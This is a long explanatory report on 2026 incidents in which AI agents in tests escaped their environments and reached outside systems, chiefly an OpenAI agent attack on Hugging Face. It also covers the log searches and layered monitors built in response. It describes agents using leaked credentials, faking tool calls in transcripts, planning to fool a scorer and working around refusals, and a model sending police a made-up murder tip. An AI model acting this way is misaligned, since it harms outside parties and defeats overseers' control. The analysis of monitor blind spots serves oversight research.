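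Older records also contained an event from the evening of 26 May, when agents on an unrelated task used Hugging Face tokens, which other people had accidentally published, to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but it was an earlier case of its agents using strangers' credentials at the same company. It happened on the day that agents first got around the internet ban through Artifactory.

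The signals remained unconnected for four more days after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. The disclosure described an attack by autonomous agents that appeared to run on software for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, according to OpenAI's report, though *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. When the identity alert arrived on 19 July, OpenAI saw no sign linking it to Hugging Face.

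Expecting staff to recognise their own agents from that description alone would be unfair, since many organisations use agents for security research. But OpenAI had found agents with administrator access only 11 days before the disclosure. The agents had been using Artifactory to fetch files from Hugging Face, so a search of its records for requests to Hugging Face would probably have found some.

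The two companies finally linked their findings by matching records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. Its investigators had also found that storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the investigators had found the server's name by 17 July, the companies could have made the link in their first conversation.

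### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face was better at connecting signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in security data. The company says that correlating several of those warnings revealed the intrusion.

It still took a while to remove the agents. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reproduces part of the company's own account, states that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, almost 58 hours after the first data left its server. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that activity peaked over the weekend, with 7,677 of the 17,613 recorded actions on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday.

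Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that during the incident, either the correlated signals did not count as an emergency or nobody was due to be paged about them at the weekend. If so, its monitors had enough coverage and recall, but the alert lacked urgency. Even so, Hugging Face knew of the intrusion about a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had an easier judgement to make, because no legitimate test explained why a stranger was running commands on its servers.

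The company also had trouble analyzing the attack logs. It first sent them to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. They finished in hours what they estimate would usually take days.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, groups the recorded actions into about 6,280 clusters. These cover only the actions that investigators could recover from logs on an outside code sandbox. About 4,900 of the clusters date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, so the company's own monitors would have had little chance of seeing that activity.

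### What METR and Redwood Research found in the records

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers worked at the company's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave them two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million relevant entries. Many entries were only fragments of files, and all the entries together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second set contained about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, most of them too long for anyone to read them all in the time available.

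The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of subagents. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers then checked selected passages by hand and traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters obstructed this work, much as commercial filters had obstructed Hugging Face, until OpenAI switched its filters off for the investigators.

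Wijk and colleagues established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack, more than 90% took part. This rate can't be generalized to all agents in the test, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, which left out the many agents that never found it.

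The chains of thought also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents that were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. From a log of actions alone, stealing answers would have looked like the obvious motive.

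### Gaps and false entries in the records

The investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent action behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample had produced well over 95% of the messages on the board. Even if they had traced all 100, by the rule of three up to about 3% of the board's messages could still have come from agents outside the sample. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because a container reset erased recent history, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the board activity.

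Other gaps are harder to measure:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The researchers reconstructed these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- Agents also communicated in other places, including outside Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory.
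- The rebuild of 6 July erased the earlier message board from the live service. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.
- A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why.

Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had regained administrator access to the system that stored it a day earlier. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely because they saw no successful attempt to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

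At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, include a tool call that the agent had faked, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would not have exposed the faked calls, but all the examples the researchers found were small and obvious, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts.

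OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This fits with the 96 transcripts only if those systems read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI is not counting small tests. Which explanation is correct matters for any monitor that relies on tool calls. The agents do not seem to have tried to alter their chains of thought, and their written reasoning about tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people.

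The use of GPT-5.6 Sol in the analysis is a further weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers found that it made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and that it often accepted an agent's own view of its conduct. They saw no case of it lying but are not confident that they would have noticed one. They could have reduced this risk by having an unrelated model repeat part of the analysis.

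OpenAI and the researchers chose the investigation's questions together. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They agreed to cover 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it responded, so the report can't explain why the warnings did not stop the agents.

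### Whether the warnings were clear only in hindsight

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it did not show the researchers running the test what their agents were doing.

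It is reasonable to argue that the May observation looks important only in hindsight. One team saw odd behaviour in one part of a very large research operation, and agents had not yet broken into anything as serious as another company's servers. That argument is weaker for 27 June, when responders knew that agents in separate runs were communicating and using a shared service to move through the network. It is weaker still for the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over that service.

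A longer pause at that point would very probably have prevented this attack, because the agents that carried it out came from runs launched on or after 7 July. It might not have prevented a similar attack later, because agents in ordinary training had also been reaching the internet since May, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded them for probing their surroundings.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames security operations more than the models' abilities. He argues that engineers should have expected the agents to break out of their environment and built extra barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. His argument is persuasive about the design, because OpenAI was deliberately testing how well the models could break into software. But better monitoring alone would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the alert worked and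 people decided to continue.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not explained the most important delays. Its report doesn't describe what the team in May did with its observation, why the on-call staff let the June run continue, or who approved the restart in July and what they knew. There may be good answers, and OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The answers are more likely to be in the internal messages and incident tickets that 15 US states have told OpenAI to preserve. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish traces of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did, but those traces would not answer these questions about people's decisions.

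## Crossings found months later by rereading stored logs

OpenAI's staff received several warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but in other cases from 2026 nobody received any. An agent did something its developer had not intended, the developer's systems logged it, and nobody read the log entry for weeks or months.

The Hugging Face incident prompted most of the searches that found these cases. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test, and two days later Anthropic began rereading the records of its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test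 environments, had left a connection open. The earliest of the three dated from April. In September Anthropic added a fourth from January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

In October Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model used a form to report a made-up sighting. A filter flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* (2026), a Czech news report, states that Anthropic found the tip 72 days later while checking a wider set of records.

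In OpenAI's best-known case, an agent researching medical spending obtained non-public data on 18 June from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the most detailed timeline, drawing on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI later found agents had also reached non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government site in June.

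Much less is known about Google's case. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. It isn't clear when Google first knew.

| Case | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | What prompted the search |
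|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | April 2026 onward | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth organisation | January 2026 | Unclear; disclosed 9 September | Unclear | Apparently the continuing review |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | A check of a wider set of records |
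| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | The review after Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: New South Wales site | June | 29 September | About 1 October | The same review |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear; confirmed about September | Unclear | Unclear |

### The delay between finding a case and reporting it

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare case and another 29 days to report it. Anthropic told the organisations in its July cases within three days, but took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), though most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the case.

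The Medicare delay mattered more because OpenAI could restrain its own agents, but only Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could repair it. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the case. Until then, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

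OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he told the inquiry the company had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Early notices will include some false alarms. Australian officials also looked into three other government sites that OpenAI's agents had visited. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the activity there appeared entirely normal. Checking a harmless visit may take a security team a few days, which seems worthwhile if early notices also let teams close a real weakness a month sooner.

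### How a retrospective search works

Investigators first define what separates a crossing from ordinary work. Anthropic's July search used a fairly clear criterion, which was whether Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. OpenAI's criterion is broader and covers activity on external systems that nobody had explicitly requested, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. A broader criterion can catch more kinds of misbehaviour, but someone then has to judge what each request implied. Anthropic's July search could not have found the police tip, because that model was meant to be on real websites.

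Next, they select the runs in which a crossing was possible. Anthropic selected 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. OpenAI is going through its records month by month, back to November 2025. It is looking for websites its models reached or changed and for any use of passwords or other credentials, according to Sada El-Balad's Arabic-language report *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*.

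Models then screen the selected runs, because there is far too much text for people to read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that searched stored transcripts for escapes from test environments and for misconfigured environments. The monitors found no escapes in the runs that used Anthropic's own containment software. They did find several misconfigurations that models had taken advantage of without compromising any outside system. Anthropic would probably not have known about these near-misses without the search.

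People then check what the models flag. Anthropic's three July cases involved six runs, or one in about 23,500. A screening model with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 141 clean runs along with those six, few enough for a small team to read. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At the same false-alarm rate, that search would produce about 481,000 false flags. People would need about 80,000 hours to read them at ten minutes each, so a search of this size needs further automatic screening before people read what is flagged.

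Finally, the investigators compare their findings with outside records. Services Australia reviewed its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email didn't describe.

A search like this gives only a minimum count, because it can miss crossings, as Anthropic's first report missed the January case. Either the selection was too narrow and left that run out of the 141,006, or the run was included and the screening failed to flag it. Reading a random sample of the runs that the screening did not flag would give a rough estimate of how many crossings it missed. If people read 3,000 of these runs and found no crossings, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 by the rule of three, or about 141 in the whole collection.

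### What OpenAI's review costs

Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to analyse 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. The company expects the review to take months and plans to add computing power. At the current rate, a 100-day review would cost more than $50 million, or $1 per gigabyte.

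OpenAI calculated that one person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would need about 66 million years to read it all. The figure is correct if the data is all English prose at six characters a word, but much of it presumably isn't prose.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity. Sada El-Balad explains that OpenAI sends a notice when its models may have exposed a weakness, even if it is unsure whether they reached sensitive information, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

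Estimates of the number of incidents vary widely. The TechRadar piece counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but puts the true number at more than 80, based on its author's own tally. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The author's company sells security services, so he has some interest in a high number, but the developers also haven't finished their searches.

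### What a log needs for a later search

The log must still exist when someone wants to search it. The same TechRadar piece warns that companies typically keep such logs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before a developer sends a notice. The Medicare case came close. Services Australia's staff were still reviewing logs on 18 September:

55 days to find the case + 29 to report it + 8 to investigate = 92 days

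With 90-day retention, the entries for 18 June would have disappeared two days earlier unless someone had saved a copy. The agency evidently still had logs to read. An organisation affected by Anthropic's January case would have needed about eight months of logs. Keeping everything that long is expensive, but a company could keep a short record of each connection for a year or more and delete the full contents sooner.

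A log also takes much less work to review if investigators can search it by destination. In the earlier example, a company has 200,000 agent runs a year, of which 200 send customer data outside. Suppose a search for outside addresses selects 6,000 runs, including 190 of the 200 crossings, and a screening model has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Search by destination first | Screen every run |
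|---|---|---|
| Runs the model reads | 6,000 | 200,000 |
| Crossings flagged | 171 | 180 |
| False flags | 58 | 1,998 |
| Checking time, at ten minutes a flag | 38 hours | 363 hours |

Screening everything finds nine more crossings but takes almost ten times as much human work, so it makes sense to start with the destinations and screen the rest as time allows.

Searching logs by destination is less useful when the agent also has good reasons to visit the same places. OpenAI had documented the Medicare case by 12 August and could then have searched for every request to an Australian government address. It found the New South Wales case 48 days later. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian attributes the gap to the volume of data. OpenAI may have found the requests early and still needed weeks to separate break-ins from ordinary research.

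Investigators also need to search the logs by agent, run, and the account and network address the agent used. The receiving service usually records only the account and the address. If an agent logs in with someone else's password, the service records that person's name. The developer and the service can then match their records only if the developer has also stored the address and the exact time.

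The receiving party's log is valuable because the agent usually can't edit it. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their own activity records. The outside investigators counted a faked tool call in only 7% of transcripts, so the two figures may measure different things, but either is high enough to justify keeping a second log.

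But the receiving party's log is rarely enough by itself. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected Claude's activity. The Philadelphia police had received the false tip, but the name and contact fields were blank, so they had little to distinguish it from a prank. Only Anthropic's transcript showed that a model had made up the sighting.

### Arora's argument about unclear boundaries

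Arora argues that a monitoring system can "only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He calls this the delegated-autonomy boundary, the point at which an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it. If a company never states where that point is, its monitors can only compare the agent's behaviour with a vague idea of good conduct.

The police tip supports his argument. Anthropic had banned five things in that test: logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions. But its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A monitor that perfectly enforced the first four bans would not have flagged this run. The fifth might apply, since a false murder tip could do harm, but it is debatable whether the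 tip was "destructive". On a strict reading of that word, the model broke none of the stated limits, even though what it did was plainly unacceptable.

The instructions in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had a related weakness. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but did not forbid anything or limit where Claude could look for the hidden information it was supposed to find. Claude did have internet access, and it treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise, at least at first. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

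Arora's own example is the Medicare agent. When one route to the data was closed to it, it tried another, and he says that the system should have treated this as a red flag. In the notation used earlier for the approval rule, his suggestion could become a condition on every event *e* in which an agent obtains something:

obtained(*e*) and an earlier refused(*a*) with service(*a*) = service(*e*) and item(*a*) = item(*e*) ⇒ there is a permission *g* for that item between *a* and *e*

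If a portal refuses a file and the agent later gets it from the same portal without new permission, the check reports a violation. If the agent finds a public copy on another site, the check passes because the service is different. The check depends on software recognising that two requests are for the same item, which is difficult when the item has a different name on each route. The check would also raise false alarms when a busy server refuses a request and accepts the next one. These might page staff too often in live monitoring, but they matter much less when selecting old runs to reread, because nobody has to respond at night.

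Many of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October would probably fit this pattern. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of them were forms of persistence, with Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't complete its task. Anthropic also acknowledged that many of the instructions were ambiguous or impossible to follow. The police tip doesn't fit. Nothing had blocked the model before it sent the form, so catching that case requires a rule about forms.

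Clear boundaries are not enough either. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident broke a clear ban on internet access. The Medicare portal's refusals were also clear, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described them as telling the agent "no". In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a usable boundary but evidently no monitor that acted on it in time.

### Whether late discovery makes logging useless

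Logging did not prevent any of these crossings. The agents had already taken the data or sent the form by the time anyone searched the logs, and a weakness in a government portal stayed open for almost three months. OpenAI and Anthropic began searching only after Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and without that, the logs might still be unread.

That is a good argument against treating stored logs as oversight, but without the logs, these events might never have been discovered. The affected organisations seem to have learned of the activity from the developer, though the facts are unclear in Google's case. Some might eventually have found traces in their own systems, but they would have struggled to identify the source.

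Stored logs also let a developer check past events against a rule written later. In July, Anthropic had no rule against submitting forms in that test, so a live monitor would have had nothing to enforce. The company can now write such a rule and search the old transcripts for other forms its models submitted.

Stored logs are also useful for testing new monitors. OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but the system's designers already knew what kind of attack it had to catch.

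Some crossings may still be recorded in logs that no one has read. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference run that used tools. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Clubic reports that the cutoff will last until the company has checked how reliably its monitoring tools catch this kind of behaviour.

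## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

Searches of old logs find crossings weeks or months after they happen. OpenAI has also built monitors that read its agents' work soon after it is done, starting with the coding agents its staff use. The first monitor, which OpenAI described in March 2026, relied on a single language model. By October, the company had four layers of monitoring and had extended them to training runs and tests.

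### The March monitor for coding agents

The March monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. It read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including its tool calls and chain of thought. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. People then reviewed the more serious cases.

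Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that in its first five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised one alert per 20,000 sessions. The total works out to about seven alerts a day, which a small team can easily read.

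The lack of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. With none in 20 million sessions, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15 per million on the rate of detectable top-level events. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may miss some events, and OpenAI had no confirmed example from this traffic with which to measure its recall.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had caught every case its employees had reported independently. This is a fair test, because the employees didn't rely on the monitor, but its strength depends on the number of reports. Suppose there were 15. If the monitor's recall for such cases is *r*, the chance that it catches all 15 is *r*¹⁵. The 95% lower bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

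*r* = 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.82

The monitor could therefore miss almost one in five of the cases that staff report and still have a 5% chance of catching all 15. With 50 reports, the lower bound on its catch rate would rise to 94%. If the 15 reports were five reports each of three kinds of misbehaviour, the bound could be as low as 37%.

A larger sample would not fix the other problem, which is that staff report only what they notice. An employee will probably notice if an agent deletes the wrong folder. An agent that opens a password file it didn't need and then finishes the task properly is much harder to spot. Suppose that staff notice 20% of crossings, and that the monitor catches all of those and half of the rest:

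overall recall = 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

This monitor would match every staff report and still miss 40% of crossings. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If some fish are easier to catch both times, the estimate is too low.

The monitor also sometimes judged agents that ran on the same model, so the two might share blind spots or even cover for each other. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that this was a concern. He said that several monitors, including older models, read each session, and that the agents' usual fault was focusing too much on completing the task. Such an agent has little reason to collude with its monitor, but later models might be different.

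OpenAI said its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. That figure excludes all other work, and the Hugging Face attack began in a cybersecurity test where these monitors were off. Coverage of the coding traffic may also have been lower than OpenAI thought. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They found that, between May and July, the monitor may have missed about 10% of the traffic it should have read from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two figures cover different months, so both could be right, but OpenAI evidently needed a better way to measure coverage.

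### The four layers described in October

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the expanded system. The early layers use little computing power and review a lot of material, while the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases. The table combines the accounts in Diario TI and the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit with OpenAI's description from August.

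| Layer | What it reads | When it runs | What it passes on | Which work skips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal signals | At every token the model produces | Everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic |
| 1: model reviewer | The recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | For frontier training and Codex, after each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or manipulation of a test | None reported |
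| 2: investigating agents | The agent's full history, the purpose of a test, and the results of code the investigators run | When the reviewer flags something | Security cases, and behaviour worth studying | None reported |
| 3: automated investigation | The transcript together with network logs, system data and past incidents | After Layer 2, for sensitive work | An alert to a person, if the evidence supports it | Less sensitive work, where Layer 2 can alert people directly |

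A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard way to build one. Researchers collect examples, label them, record the activations at one stage of the network and fit a logistic regression, which computes

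score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that the labelled bad examples score near 1 and the others near 0. In a toy model with activations (2, 0, 1), weights (1.5, −0.5, −1) and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. A real model has thousands of activations, but calculating the score still takes far less computation than producing the token, so OpenAI can do it for every token.

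OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms, which become more likely as a run gets longer. If a probe fires wrongly on one token in a million, and the errors are independent, a run of 10,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false flag and a run of a million tokens has a 63% chance. NDTV Profit reports that frontier training and Codex traffic skip the probes because the probes are so sensitive. That traffic goes straight to the reviewer, presumably because the probes would flag so much of it that screening would save little.

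The reviewer in Layer 1 gets the same context that the agent had when it acted, which helps it judge whether copying a customer table, for example, was theft or what the user asked for. A long turn can delay the review, because a turn runs from the user's request to the agent's final reply and can last for hours. OpenAI also reviews the work when an agent on a long task runs out of room for text and replaces its earlier work with a summary. The company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for frontier training and Codex, which would prevent such delays.

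Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for cases that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its isolated environment. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study, even if it needs no intervention. Both can look up what a test was for, which should reduce false alarms but could also lead them to excuse too much, as staff may have done with the port sweep of 27 June. Investigators therefore need to know what the test required as well as its general subject.

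Layer 3 adds independent records. If an agent faked a tool call in its transcript, as some did in July, a network log would still show the real connection. OpenAI's alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases, which might have linked the separate warnings about Artifactory.

Layer 3 compares transcripts with network logs, but it never examines a transcript that looks clean to the earlier layers. OpenAI's ordinary security tools partly fill this gap because they start from network and account records, which is how they detected the port sweep.

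A crossing also has to get through every layer before a person hears about it. If each of the four layers passed on 95% of the real crossings it received, people would see

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of them. Extra walls around a building make a break-in harder because an intruder has to get past them all. Here, a crossing goes unnoticed if any one layer drops it, so adding another filter can remove false alarms but can't raise recall.

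OpenAI now applies the system much more widely than the March monitor. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model uses tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring all tool-using internal deployments of its frontier models by 18 November.

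### The random check of unflagged traffic

OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, to estimate how many crossings the probes miss.

Suppose the probes leave 1,000,000 cases unflagged, the reviewer reads 50,000 of them, and people confirm four crossings. Each sampled case stands for 20 cases, so

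estimated misses = 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80

About 76 of those are in traffic that the reviewer never read. The estimate of the total is rough because the reviewer found only four, and its 95% interval runs from 22 to 205. OpenAI can still use it to estimate the probes' recall. If the probes had correctly flagged 320 other crossings, their recall would be 320 out of 400, or 80%.

The method works badly when misses are very rare. If the million cases contained only ten, the chance of sampling at least one would be

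1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

More often than not, the sample would contain none. An empty sample is compatible with nearly 60 misses, but OpenAI might take it to mean that the probes had missed nothing. This check is therefore likely to miss a single agent that does something serious once.

The sample is more likely to include an agent from a large group. If 60 agents took part in one crossing and the probes missed them all, a 5% sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the sample would almost certainly have included several if the monitors had been running. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what they were doing.

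The sample's other limitation is that it counts only the probes' misses that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer detects half of the crossings it reads, the true number of misses in the first example is 160, not 80. A kind of misbehaviour that both layers miss won't be counted at all. OpenAI could reduce this problem by sending part of the sample to people, or to the investigators who can see network logs, regardless of the reviewer's verdict. The company lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of testing the monitors, and those may serve this purpose.

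### Paging, pausing and paying for it

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's rules for responding. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-severity alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

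Under this rule, staff would need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come roughly two hours before the agents were reading stolen secrets, if someone had given the alert the highest severity.

By October, top-priority alerts typically reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging was on. Diario TI reports, however, that only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. Pages about other traffic go out only in working hours, and OpenAI has disabled them for internal Codex traffic. These limits are meant to keep false alarms from waking people too often.

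A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week, and agents also run at night. If crossings are equally likely at all hours, about three-quarters of those outside frontier training will happen when nobody gets paged. ExploitGym was a test, so on a literal reading of these rules, a repeat of the July incident might trigger pages only during working hours.

OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert about it within 30 minutes. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically, according to NDTV Profit. Automatic pauses work even when nobody is awake to respond, but a team may lose its weekend run to a false alarm on a Friday night. That risk is probably worth accepting for a cybersecurity test, but less obviously so for an agent tidying documentation.

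Stopping an agent also takes time. In November OpenAI described Control Room, a system that stops further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team never wrote a shutdown procedure. If delivery takes 15 minutes and the decision takes 30, a run could continue for about 46 minutes after the first alert.

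OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the work it monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. The probes help explain the variation. Suppose reading a run takes the reviewer 30% as much compute as producing it. If the probes aren't used on a workload, the reviewer reads everything, which adds 30%. If the probes flag 10% of a workload, the reviewer reads that share plus 5% of the rest, or 14.5% in all, which adds about 4%. The later layers add more compute.

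When customers use models above its Critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI also monitors the models' tool use, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. The monitoring system can pause a conversation where OpenAI supports this, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

### Keeping the monitors out of the reward

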